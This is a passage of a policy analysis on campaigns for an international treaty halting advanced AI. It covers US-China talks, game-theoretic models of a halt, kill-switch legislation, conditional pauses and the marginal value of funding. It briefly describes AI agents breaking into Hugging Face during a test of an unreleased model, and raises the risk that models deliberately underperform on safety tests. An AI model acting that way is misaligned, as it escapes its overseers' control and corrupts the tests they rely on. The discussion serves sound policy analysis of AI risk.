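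Amodei's essays also favour milder measures. In September he argued for slowing AI down enough for safety work to keep up. His November sequel proposes independent safety tests, government power to block unsafe models, and perhaps a 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful new model can help develop its successor. These rules would slow AI development but allow it to continue. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he might later support a halt, but only if he changes his mind about whether safe AI is possible.

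The same is true of most of what governments have done. In September, world leaders at the United Nations called for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building." Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed the words in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) but wanted practical solutions. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House that month is voluntary, so it can't stop a company that wants to go ahead.

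The talks between the United States and China matter more, because no halt could work without both countries. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House summit that followed, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The next round was due by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

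Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing models before release. Afterwards he announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the summit included this, and it isn't clear whether the dialogue also held a separate session. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the summit, held days after Washington tightened its restrictions on chip exports, produced a pledge of greater cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December.

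These talks would not limit the training of any AI model, but they could still make a treaty easier to reach. MIRI's outline of how to reach one starts with a modest joint promise about dangerous uses of AI, and an agreement to keep humans in charge of military decisions is one such promise. The incident channel may also help. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to share. A treaty would need similar practices. However, a hotline could also persuade both governments that they have done enough.

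The clearest evidence that a halt is unlikely is Trump's own position. He said in September that the United States would not slow down, and VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, though he has also said that "we have to be careful" with it. Xi has gone further, urging Trump in Shenzhen to help ensure that AI "remains under human control", but this is not an offer to stop building it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes this account of Xi's request from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

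Given this evidence, the worked example's chance of a treaty without a disaster should be very low until at least January 2029, when Trump leaves office, and somewhat higher after that because of the bills and public warnings. The bills and warnings are weaker evidence about the 15%. After nearly 700 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the two governments agreed on a hotline. The break-in was far smaller than the disaster in the example, so we can't infer from their mild response what they would do after a large one.

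### Forecasts that affect the outcome

The notes to Clearer Thinking's May 2026 podcast episode with Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, raise the question of whether resignation is "part of the danger". Forecasts of a treaty's chances can affect those chances, because what a government expects its rival to do can change what it does itself.

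Suppose two states must each decide whether to halt or race, without knowing what the other will choose. These are one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same.

| | The other state halts | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **Halt** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 4 | 4 |

Both states do best if they both halt, and a state does worst if it halts alone, because the other races ahead anyway. If a state thinks that the other has a probability *p* of halting, its expected payoff is 10*p* from halting and 4 from racing, so it will halt only if *p* is at least 40%.

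If both states put the treaty's chances at 30%, they will both race, whereas at 60% they will both halt. Either way, each state will see its estimate confirmed by what the other does. The states' interests are the same in both cases, and only their expectations differ. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, while any of them can catch a hare alone.

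A forecaster whom both states trusted couldn't simply report the odds of a halt, because they would depend on what she reported. If she announced a 20% chance that either state would halt, neither would. If she announced 60%, both would, and her forecast would look too low.

Governments base their views of each other on intelligence, diplomacy, and what the other side says and does, rather than on campaign newsletters. Trump's refusal to slow down gives Chinese officials a reason to expect a race. If everyone in Washington assumes that China would never agree to halt, nobody will seriously ask, and the assumption could be wrong for years without anyone finding out. Campaigners can counter this by getting officials to ask, or legislators to say publicly that they would support a halt if China joined. Announcing that a treaty has good odds probably does much less, although it may matter to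 supporters.

### Where confidence stops helping

In the example, confidence that its rival will halt leads a state to halt because each state prefers a joint halt to any other outcome. Suppose instead that racing while the other halts is worth 12, because the winner gets to dominate the loser. A state then does better by racing whether it is certain its rival will halt (12 instead of 10) or certain its rival will race (4 instead of 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state races whatever it believes about its rival, so optimism cannot bring about a joint halt.

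Some influential people talk as if they want to win the AI race, though they may also be pessimistic about each other's intentions. Bessent wants American companies to keep their lead. Amodei's first reason for rejecting a halt is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. McGuire told the Council on Foreign Relations that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

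MIRI's answer is that nobody can win the race. The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a page titled *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, which answers, "Not if they understand the threat." If racing kills everyone, its payoff is no better than that of halting alone, whatever the other state does. With 0 in place of both 4s and the 12, even a small chance that the other state will halt makes halting worthwhile.

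This is a good argument if governments accept the premise. The website concedes that a reckless state might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95% chance of bringing great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Trump calls the technology "almost completely good". To change his mind, a campaigner would need evidence about how AI behaves and how hard it is to align, rather than assurances that China is likely to sign.

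Enforcement can also change the payoffs. Suppose that inspections and sanctions cut the reward for racing against a state that halts from 12 to 6. If a state thinks the other will halt with probability *p*, racing is now worth 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 2*p*, and halting is still worth 10*p*, so it will halt if *p* is at least 50%. The problem is again one of trust, and greater confidence that the other state will halt can help. But this depends on inspections that work. Scher thinks that inspectors could find the large data centres and track new chips from the few factories that make them. He is less sure about small data centres, says that methods for checking what chips are doing are at an early stage, and calls the ban on AI research a weak point because verifying it "looks pretty hard". A government that expects its rival to get away with a secret project has a good reason not to sign,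 even if it would like a treaty.

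## What the campaign leaves behind if no treaty comes

Suppose a campaigner puts the chance of a halt treaty at 5%. In the other 95% of cases, the value of her work depends on what it leaves behind. That might be a legal power to shut AI down, plans that officials can use in a crisis, weaker laws, or a public that understands the danger better. The campaign could also make things worse.

### The off switch

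MIRI's fallback, the off switch, would need international controls on computing power that could stop any dangerous AI development, and a quick procedure for using them. Building these could take years, so MIRI wants governments to start before they agree that a halt is necessary. It expects the idea to appeal to people who worry more about terrorism or instability than about extinction.

MIRI was right that an off switch can attract people who would not support a halt. At a conference on 8 October 2026, the Republican congressman Brett Guthrie and the Democrat Ted Lieu both said that slowing AI down was not an option but backed a "kill switch" for dangerous systems, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*.

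But their kill switch is much more limited than MIRI's off switch. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down an AI system, and fine it $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). The bill covers only systems that cost over $100 million to train and that brought in at least $500 million in the previous year for a company offering them to others. A newly trained model has earned nothing, so the bill could fail to cover even the most dangerous system in the world.

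The bill also excludes incidents that happen during structured testing, so it probably wouldn't have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which began inside a test of an unreleased model.

Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, comes closer to what MIRI wants, though neither bill would apply to data centres in China. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development, not just its products, if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

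In late November, Lieu's bill was still in committee, though he hoped to pass it before the new Congress arrives in January. A simpler Senate bill, which would leave the companies in control of the kill switch, stalled on 16 September when its sponsor tried to fast-track it and Senator Rand Paul objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would need a kill switch in prescription software.

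It is hard to say how much of this the treaty campaign caused. OpenAI's agents probably did more for Lieu's bill than any campaigner. Demands for a halt may have helped by making a kill switch look moderate, since Lieu promotes his bill partly by saying it wouldn't prevent anyone from developing AI. They could also have given politicians who oppose a halt a reason to pass a small measure and do nothing more.

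### Groundwork for a crisis

After a shock, officials want to act quickly and tend to choose from whatever is ready. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI therefore argue, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that a movement has to build its capacity before the crisis comes.

In May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face break-in, the British MP Alex Sobel backed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the government shut down data centres and AI models, according to Computer Weekly. He had worked on it with ControlAI, which describes the proposal in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The full clause, in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would require data centres to install shutdown equipment, hold regular drills, and investigate what went wrong before they could restart.

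The House of Commons evidently didn't adopt it, because in September Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power in the House of Lords, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. By then the break-in had given him a much better argument. The groundwork had helped bring a shutdown power up for consideration, but the government still refused it. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the government said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models at home wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere.

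The government did take a small step, though. On 19 October it proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. This appears to be the clause described in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), which says it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Campaigners may have helped bring this about, or the break-in may have been enough by itself. The best way to tell would be to check whether officials used anything the campaigners had prepared.

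Staying ready also costs money. PauseAI needs about $300,000 a year to survive, and in mid-2026 it had enough to last until October. To take an invented figure, if a suitable crisis had a 10% chance of happening each year, the average wait would be ten years, and keeping PauseAI alive that long would cost about $3 million. A draft law is much cheaper to maintain than a staff, but someone has to update its limits as training becomes more efficient.

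### Weaker laws on the way

MIRI worried in 2024 that most laws meant to keep humanity alive would be "ground down into ineffective compromises". Even modest proposals have moved slowly in Congress. Eleven bills containing most of a bipartisan AI package cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

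A weak law can also replace a stronger one. The FRONTIER Act would require developers of the largest models to report safety incidents and accept outside reviews, but as introduced it would override state safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. In November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed keeping state laws that offer more protection, though Broadband Breakfast noted that she had not yet published the new text. Any state rules the Act removes would reduce what campaigners gain from it.

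Some weak laws would still be useful to a later halt, such as those that provide for inspectors or incident reports, because a treaty would need both. A law that only asks companies to publish their good intentions would add very little.

### Public understanding

In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI that she agreed with its position but needed more public support. Campaigners hope that voters who understand the risk will make it safe for politicians like her to act.

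PauseAI has made some progress. About 300 people joined its London march that month, up from a handful at its first protest in 2023, and its supporters have sent thousands of emails to politicians in fourteen countries. These numbers measure activity, and 300 people is a small crowd in national politics. A better sign is that PauseAI's conference in Brussels led Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, to suggest restricting AI development beyond certain levels of capability.

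A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on da Rui and Fournes' post, estimated that about half of new members care much more about other problems with AI than about extinction. If the treaty fails, many of those members may move on to campaigns about jobs or data centres.

Campaigners can't claim all the credit for public alarm about AI, because people inside the industry have also taught the public a lot about the risks. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

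### Credibility, polarisation and appearances

MIRI accepted in 2024 that its bluntness might lead people to discount it or stop inviting it to meetings for a while. Officials could also stop listening to other groups that sound similar. Guthrie's position is modest evidence against this, because he rejects a moratorium but still supports a kill switch.

There is some evidence of polarisation, but it's hard to blame on campaigners. On 14 September, Trump called the claim that AI will take over the world a "hoax" while attacking company leaders who had asked for a slower pace. The planned American ban on superintelligence comes from Sanders and Casar, both on the left, while Republicans and Democrats have both sponsored kill-switch proposals. A campaigner who presents a kill switch as the first step to a ban could therefore lose Republican votes for the switch.

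A false alarm matters most if the danger is real but comes later than predicted. If AI turns out to be safe, it does the world little harm for MIRI to look foolish. But if campaigners predict a disaster by 2030 and it is still on its way in 2033, people may have stopped listening when they most need to. One reader of MIRI's communications strategy complained that MIRI rarely makes new predictions that people could check before the disaster itself. Without such predictions, the public can't easily tell whether a warning is early or wrong.

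Public pressure might also lead companies to choose safety work that looks good over more useful work. In 2023, one researcher argued that the best alignment research was technical and hard to explain, so companies under pressure might expand their public relations departments instead of doing more of that research.

One later case is ambiguous. In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter organised an open letter, signed by sixty policymakers, to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, which had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without first letting Britain's AI Security Institute test it. A couple of months later, according to da Rui and Fournes, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro. The letter may not have been the reason. Outside testing is real safety work, but it is also easy for the public to see, so it is the kind a company worried about appearances would choose.

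### Getting half a pause

The campaign could also fail by winning a halt in only some of the countries that matter. In an online debate in 2023, a critic argued that this was the realistic result of successful lobbying and would be worse than no pause.

The critic's first reason was that alignment researchers learn by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong. With nothing stronger than GPT-4 to work on, they would fall back on the kind of theory that achieved little before 2020. Chips would keep improving during the pause. If computing power per dollar doubled every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. AI might then improve too suddenly for anyone to catch mistakes. Research would also move to secret laboratories and countries with looser rules, and the least cautious researchers would probably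 go first.

A treaty that covered every major power would answer much of the last objection, and PauseAI says it never asks for a unilateral pause. MIRI wants the halt to last until researchers trust their alignment methods, which would make a sudden jump afterwards less dangerous. The critic also feared that enforcing a global halt would require a world government that could become a permanent tyranny. MIRI thinks this risk is relatively low if countries build the off switch together, and higher if one country wins the AI race and then imposes a halt on the others.

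But campaigners can't choose which half of their demand a legislature passes. Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence, for example, would bind companies only in Britain. Google DeepMind, based in London, could respond by moving its most advanced training to California.

No country has imposed such a pause, so the predictions about chips and relocation remain untested. The evidence for the argument about learning from real models is mixed. Nobody could have studied the Hugging Face attack by experimenting on GPT-4. But the argument also depends on people noticing problems quickly, and according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the agents exchanged 70,000 messages over several days without anyone noticing.

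### Pausing when tests show danger

The researcher who worried about appearances proposed a conditional pause. Developers would continue until a model reached a set level of danger in standard tests, such as completing 80% of the tasks needed to copy itself and survive without human help, with 80% reliability. They would then stop until they could show that the risk wouldn't arise.

A conditional pause would give researchers stronger models to study. It would also be easier to pass, because nobody would have to give up what they were already doing. The researcher expected political will to grow as models became visibly dangerous, so a pause that started later might last longer. Its main drawback is that it is harder to explain to the public than "stop".

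MIRI warns that the tests could fail because a model might deliberately underperform, or because its abilities might improve faster than the tests do. Another participant in the 2023 debate pointed out that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for a bad test result may start too late. Da Rui and Fournes defend the simpler demand because they think a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options".

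Events since then support the researcher's view of the politics. Guthrie and Lieu will consider stopping a dangerous system but not slowing the whole industry, and Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a small voluntary pause for safety work. We still don't know whether tests will give enough warning.

A conditional pause and an off switch would work better together. The pause needs a switch to enforce it, and the pause's conditions would give the switch the trigger it needs, agreed by officials in advance. Without that trigger, a minister would have to decide whether to use the switch in the middle of a crisis, under pressure from the companies.

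### What survives failure

A campaigner can sort her work by asking what each part would be worth if governments never signed.

| What the campaign produces | Its value without a treaty |
|---|---|
| A legal power to stop training runs | Keeps most of its value within one country |
| Methods for finding chips and checking their use | Useful for smaller agreements |
| Draft laws and trained organisers | Useful while someone keeps them up to date |
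| Public understanding of the risk | Useful for most safety laws, but may fade |
| Rules for an international inspectorate | Little value unless states agree to something similar |
| A promise to halt if a rival does | No direct effect unless the rival halts |
| A ban in one country | Stays in force, but may push research elsewhere |

A campaigner who gives the treaty a 1% chance should probably spend more of her time on the items in the first four rows than one who gives it a 20% chance.

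### When to stop

When campaigners expect to fail, failure is only weak evidence that their approach is wrong. Suppose a campaigner is 50% confident that her approach works. If it does, it has a 2% chance of producing a treaty within two years, and otherwise it has none. If two years pass without a treaty, her confidence should fall only to 49.5%.

She can learn more from a smaller goal. Suppose an approach that works has a 60% chance of getting a shutdown power through one house of a legislature in that time, while one that doesn't work still sees it happen 10% of the time, thanks to other people. If no house passes one, her confidence should fall to

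(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.20 / 0.65 ≈ 0.31

or 31%. These numbers are invented too, but writing down her own would tell her which results ought to change her mind.

Campaigners often count every by-product as a success. If Congress passes a kill-switch bill, they can claim a fallback, and if Congress rejects it, they can still say they raised awareness. They can also treat an AI disaster as proof that they were right, and the absence of one as a sign that their pressure may have made companies careful. PauseAI used its new rapid-response system when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model, and volunteers said the message helped them explain the issue to others. That is useful, but it doesn't show that any politician changed course.

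Da Rui and Fournes do better than most by listing five ways their movement could go wrong and the warning signs for each. If PauseAI were taking money from better projects, for example, they would consider shrinking it or merging it with another group. They also say they would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. But they don't name a result or a date that would convince them the movement isn't working.

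A treaty campaign could set rules like these in advance, with its own dates and numbers:

- If developers can train dangerous models on hardware that inspectors can't find, end the treaty campaign, because nobody could enforce the treaty. MIRI already warns that controlling chips will become much less promising if their supply chain expands.
- If no country with a leading AI company has a legal power to stop a training run by the end of 2028, move half the budget to other work. Governments that refuse the smaller request are unlikely to grant the larger one.
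- After each serious AI incident, ask officials whether they used anything the campaign had prepared. If they say no twice, stop paying for that kind of groundwork.
- If most legislators who support weaker safety laws tell an independent interviewer that the campaign makes those laws harder to pass, change its message or close its public side.
- If independent researchers broadly agree that their alignment methods would work on a superintelligence, stop asking for a halt.

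Staff whose salaries depend on the campaign will be tempted to extend the deadlines, so a funder should hold a copy of the list.

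## Comparing the treaty with the other routes

If MIRI is right that every other plan is even less likely to work than the treaty, a donor with $10 million still doesn't know where to send it. Her money can only make one of the plans slightly more likely to succeed, so she needs to know which plan it would help most. Political parties have the same problem before an election. They send most of their volunteers to seats where a few hundred more conversations could change the result, not to the seats they are most likely to win, because they would win those anyway.

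So she needs to know the marginal effect of each option, which is how much one more unit of effort changes the chance of a good outcome. "Likelier than any alternative" is the wrong test for her, as it was for a recruit choosing a career.

### Working out the marginal effect

The same formula works for any route:

value of effort = (rise in the chance that the route succeeds) × (chance of a good outcome if it succeeds − chance of a good outcome if it doesn't) + side effects

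A treaty succeeds here if the major powers sign it and the halt holds. Alignment research succeeds if researchers find methods that work on a superintelligence before anyone builds one. A good outcome means humanity avoids an AI catastrophe. Side effects are all the other ways an effort changes the chance of a good outcome, such as by making a kill-switch law easier or harder to pass.

Here are some invented numbers for what the donor's $10 million might do.

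| | Treaty campaign | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success without the money | 2% | 8% |
| Chance of success with the money | 2.5% | 8.2% |
| Chance of a good outcome if it succeeds | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of a good outcome if it doesn't | 10% | 10% |
| Side effects | −0.05 points | none |

The totals, in percentage points, are

treaty: 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.10) − 0.05 = 0.20

research: 0.2 × (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.16

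The treaty is the better use of $10 million, even though research is four times as likely to succeed and would do more good if it did. The money raises the treaty's chance of success by half a point, but raises that of research by only a fifth of a point. If the campaign's side effects were −0.15 points instead of −0.05, however, its total would fall to 0.10 and research would be the better use.

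The example is slightly inconsistent, because the treaty column implies an 11% overall chance of a good outcome and the research column implies about 16%. The donor can't believe both. If she settles on the higher figure, the chance of a good outcome without a treaty has to be about 15.5% rather than 10%, since researchers might succeed anyway. The treaty's total then drops to 0.17, barely ahead of research. Real estimates need the same check.

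If money goes further on a treaty than on other routes, the most likely reason is that fewer people already fund work on one. Suppose each doubling of spending on a route adds the same amount to its chance of success. An extra dollar then does ten times as much for a route that gets $20 million a year as for an equally promising one that gets $200 million. This assumption can be wrong for a campaign, because a movement may achieve nothing until it reaches a certain size. The first few million dollars would then do less than the next few.

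### Dickens's "less bad" plan

Michael Dickens, who reviews AI charities before he donates to them, wrote in November 2025 that he wanted his donations to raise the chance of a global ban on superintelligence that would last until someone proves it safe. He agreed with the critics who say that a pause isn't feasible, and said he didn't think it would work. He also didn't think that milder regulation would work or that alignment researchers would find a way to prevent extinction. He called the ban a bad plan, but "less bad than anything else I've heard".

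Dickens puts the risk of doom at around 50%, and if humanity survives, he expects luck to be the reason. Today's alignment methods might turn out to be good enough. Superintelligence might be decades away, or AI might improve slowly enough for researchers to fix problems as they appear. A warning shot might frighten world leaders into acting, or he might have misunderstood the alignment problem. He thinks each of these is unlikely, but that together they give decent odds of survival.

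He admitted that he had no strong argument for putting the ban first. "It just seems true to me", he wrote. He reasoned that the other plans are worse than people think and a pause is less hopeless, and he relied mostly on the first claim. To support the second, he recalled the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He would have thought it unlikely to attract much attention, but it attracted a great deal. He also pointed out that MIRI argues from near-certainty of doom and that, as far as he knew, nobody had made a good case for a pause to people who are less sure.

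Parts of such a case appear in different places in his writing. He prefers a ban to milder rules because nobody knows how to write rules that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone, so even a successful campaign for milder rules might not help much. He also thinks, though he holds this view weakly, that a pause would give people time to deal with other dangers, including misuse of AI and the gradual loss of human influence. After reviewing the best studies he could find, he concluded that peaceful nationwide protests have a positive effect. He was less confident about small protests like PauseAI's.

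Dickens chose his charity using a test much closer to the marginal one. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, partly because it organises letters to members of Congress. He thought these campaigns were valuable and that nobody else was running them. He acknowledged that the group's protests had produced no big visible effect in the past year, and counted this as weak evidence against them.

He applied the marginal test more explicitly to the risk that an AI aligned with humans would be bad for animals. If there is an 80% chance that it would also be good for them, the remaining 20% is smaller than his estimate of the chance of doom. But work on that problem gets much less than a fifth of the money that AI safety gets, so another dollar might do more good there. He kept donating to the campaign for a pause because he thought the particular work he favoured was at least as short of money.

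### What a strong argument would need

A strong argument for Dickens's ranking would include an estimate of each number in the formula and show that the treaty stays ahead when those estimates vary within a reasonable range. Campaigners could collect some of this evidence. PauseAI US could pick half of the undecided congressional offices at random, direct its letters to those, and compare how many members from each half later sponsor a bill. The result would provide some evidence of how much spending $40,000 influences Congress, but much less evidence about influencing the Chinese government.

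The value of the extra time is harder to estimate. A halt is worth much more if ten more years would raise the chance of solving alignment from 20% to 70% than if they would raise it only to 30%, in which case most of the campaign's effort would go into postponing the same disaster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with its own plan for a slowdown, has been trying to survey researchers it respects on this question. Alignment researchers could help by saying what they would do with another $10 million and how much they think it would achieve.

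Some people want to pause only when AI reaches human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and could help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) accepts that an immediate pause would be hard to arrange but thinks a later one would be harder still. If he is right, an early pause is more likely to succeed than a late one, but a donor would still need to know whether campaigning for either is a better use of her money than research.

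### Shutdown or controlled takeoff

The closest alternative to a halt treaty is a treaty for a controlled takeoff, in which governments would supervise AI development together and let it continue slowly, using AI systems that they could still control to help with alignment research. This would need much of the same cooperation as a halt. Chatham House, a London policy institute, calls that cooperation "near impossible" for now and thinks it may come only after a crisis.

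Raymond Arnold, who helps run LessWrong under the name Raemon, prefers a shutdown, but thinks a controlled takeoff would be much better than what is happening now. He has heard people support a controlled takeoff while dismissing a shutdown as impossible, and he doubts that a controlled takeoff is much easier to get. Both plans start by moving the world's AI chips to places where inspectors can monitor them. He argues that once governments take the danger seriously enough to agree to that, a full stop will no longer seem outlandish.

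Arnold also thinks a shutdown is simpler than a controlled takeoff, in which officials have to keep deciding which training runs are safe and companies have a strong incentive to influence them. "Guys, everyone just stop" is an easier rule for rivals to agree on and check. A shutdown would also take commercial pressure off the people who judge whether a system is safe. In the formula, he disputes both the chance of getting a controlled takeoff that works and the chance of a good outcome from one that only appears to work.

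Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, accepted that a shutdown is simpler but replied that a controlled takeoff is much more viable. Many experts think alignment is difficult but achievable. As a typical example, he cited the researcher Paul Christiano, who he said put the risk from misalignment at about 20%. Political leaders tend to be old, and some might accept those odds for a chance that superintelligence would cure ageing before they die. Another incentive is that whoever builds it first might control the future. Herd therefore expects government projects to continue even if a treaty bans private ones. At best, he hopes for an agreement that allows perhaps one American and one Chinese project and bans the rest.

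Others in the discussion doubted that leaders think like this. They argued that most people would be horrified by a 5% chance of destroying the world, whatever they stood to gain, and that many consider radical life extension science fiction. Herd agreed about most people but not about what powerful people would choose in private. He disagrees with Arnold about how likely a halt is to succeed. He doesn't think a halt would be bad, and he says publicly that everyone should shut AI development down.

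The most detailed plan for a controlled takeoff is Plan A, from AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown that delays superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, sounds a lot like MIRI when he talks about it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he considers it the least bad plan he knows of, and he and his co-authors give it or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone".

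These estimates are almost enough to work out the middle of the formula. Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not that AIs would turn on people under current conditions. If "more likely than not" means 60%, and nothing else goes wrong, the chance of a good outcome is 40% without Plan A and 85% with it. Each percentage point that a campaigner adds to the chance of Plan A would then raise the chance of a good outcome by 0.45 points. Kokotajlo hasn't said how much it would cost to add a point to Plan A's chance.

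The AI 2040 team also considered a shutdown, which they call Plan S. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that they rejected it because they expect any agreement to be unstable. Eli Lifland, a co-author, puts the chance that a deal collapses or becomes badly weakened within five years at 35–40%. If a deal collapses after three years, researchers will have much less to show for that time under a shutdown than under careful development, which would have given them three years of help from better AI.

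This matters a lot for MIRI's halt, which could last for decades. A constant risk of 37.5% every five years would leave a deal only a 6% chance of surviving intact for thirty years. The risk would probably fall over time, because governments get used to agreements that work. AI 2040 also expects the risk to fall somewhat, and puts the chance of serious decline by 2040, about ten years into its deal, at around 50% instead of the 61% that a constant rate would give. But a campaigner who wants a thirty-year halt should still have some idea of what would keep it going through seven American presidential elections.

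A shutdown could include a safeguard in case it collapses. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter proposed that governments destroy many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. If the deal then failed, he thought it would take ten to twenty years to rebuild the industry and train advanced AI again, which would leave time for a new deal. An author replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that a secret project with 100,000 hidden chips would gain a bigger advantage if nobody else had any. In another reply, the AI Futures Project team said that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". Since Plan A's leading advocates are this unsure, a donor has little reason to be confident that either plan is better.

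Critics of Plan A suspect that an AI able to do the hardest parts of alignment research would already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, a shutdown would lose little by giving up the extra years of AI help that Lifland wants to use during a slowdown.

### Halting without enough support

The route Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, prefers depends on political support. If support for preventing an AI takeover were broad, strong and durable, he thinks the US government should stop companies from building bigger models and pay for a huge amount of safety research. But he thinks such support is a very long way off. Until then, he would rather an AI company that can delay only for a limited time followed a careful development plan than shut down.

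Greenblatt particularly wants the support to be durable because he too worries about a sudden jump in AI when a pause ends. He questions how much good a halt would do if it succeeded only on paper. A campaigner who agrees with him might spend her time building lasting support in both parties, even if that makes a treaty less likely this year.

In a short review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, wrote that a worldwide halt was extremely unlikely to happen. He also thought it could do harm if governments implemented it badly, for instance by stopping the leading companies while others caught up. He complained that demanding a halt distracts people from practical work on safety and governance.

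MIRI agrees with the first of these claims, so the other two matter more. The worry about laggards concerns the chance of a good outcome after a partial halt. The worry about distraction concerns a side effect of campaigning. MacAskill once tried to persuade a potential donor to start giving to AI safety, someone who could have doubled philanthropic spending on it. The person took "AI safety" to mean "stop AI development", thought that was a dumb idea, and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's *TIME* article was largely to blame. Losing one donor of that size could cancel out years of campaigning. But this is a single case, the cause is a guess, and some donors must have started giving because of the same article. MacAskill is fairly agnostic about whether the book's message does more harm than good.

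He would rather combine many technical and political measures that each help a little, including ways to slow down AI development at its most dangerous stage. In the exchange that followed *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called for this "everything and the kitchen sink" approach and gave 1–40% as the sort of range he had in mind for the risk of an AI takeover. A critic asked how a lot of small measures could add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that doesn't kill everyone. That is a reasonable question if alignment needs decades. But if the risk is 5%, and ten measures could each remove a tenth of what remains, together they would reduce it to about 1.7%.

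### If doom is less likely than campaigners think

MacAskill said he didn't know anyone who thought the risk was only 10% and that a global moratorium was the only good way to reduce it. This suggests that people may rank the treaty highly because they overrate the danger. The earlier example assumed a 90% chance of catastrophe if neither route succeeded. A successful treaty removed five-ninths of that risk and successful research removed eight-ninths. Keeping those fractions, and everything else, the totals change like this:

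| Chance of catastrophe if the route fails | Treaty campaign | Alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 points | 0.16 points |
| 50% | 0.09 points | 0.09 points |
| 10% | −0.02 points | 0.02 points |

Every route is worth less when the chance of catastrophe is lower. The treaty campaign loses the most value because its benefits shrink while its side effects stay the same size. With these numbers, it beats the other routes only if the chance of catastrophe is above 50%, which is roughly Dickens's estimate.

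*AI pause can be the best course of action* disagrees with MacAskill and defends a pause even if the risk is only 5%. It puts the risk at 70%, but argues that people debate that number too much and rarely ask whether racing ahead is the best way to handle such a big change. That is a fair complaint about government policy, since removing even a 5% risk of ruin is well worth it if a pause does little enough harm. But at that level of risk, a donor who raised the chance of a treaty by half a percentage point would remove at most 0.025 points of risk, which is less than the campaign's side effects in the example. She could therefore be right to spend her money on something else even if governments should pause.

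How much a broken treaty would matter also depends on one's estimate of doom. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* warns that if a slowdown deal collapsed, the race to superintelligence would be much faster than if there had never been a deal. Forethought points out that this hardly matters to someone who already puts the risk of extinction at 99%, but matters a great deal to someone who puts it at 10%.

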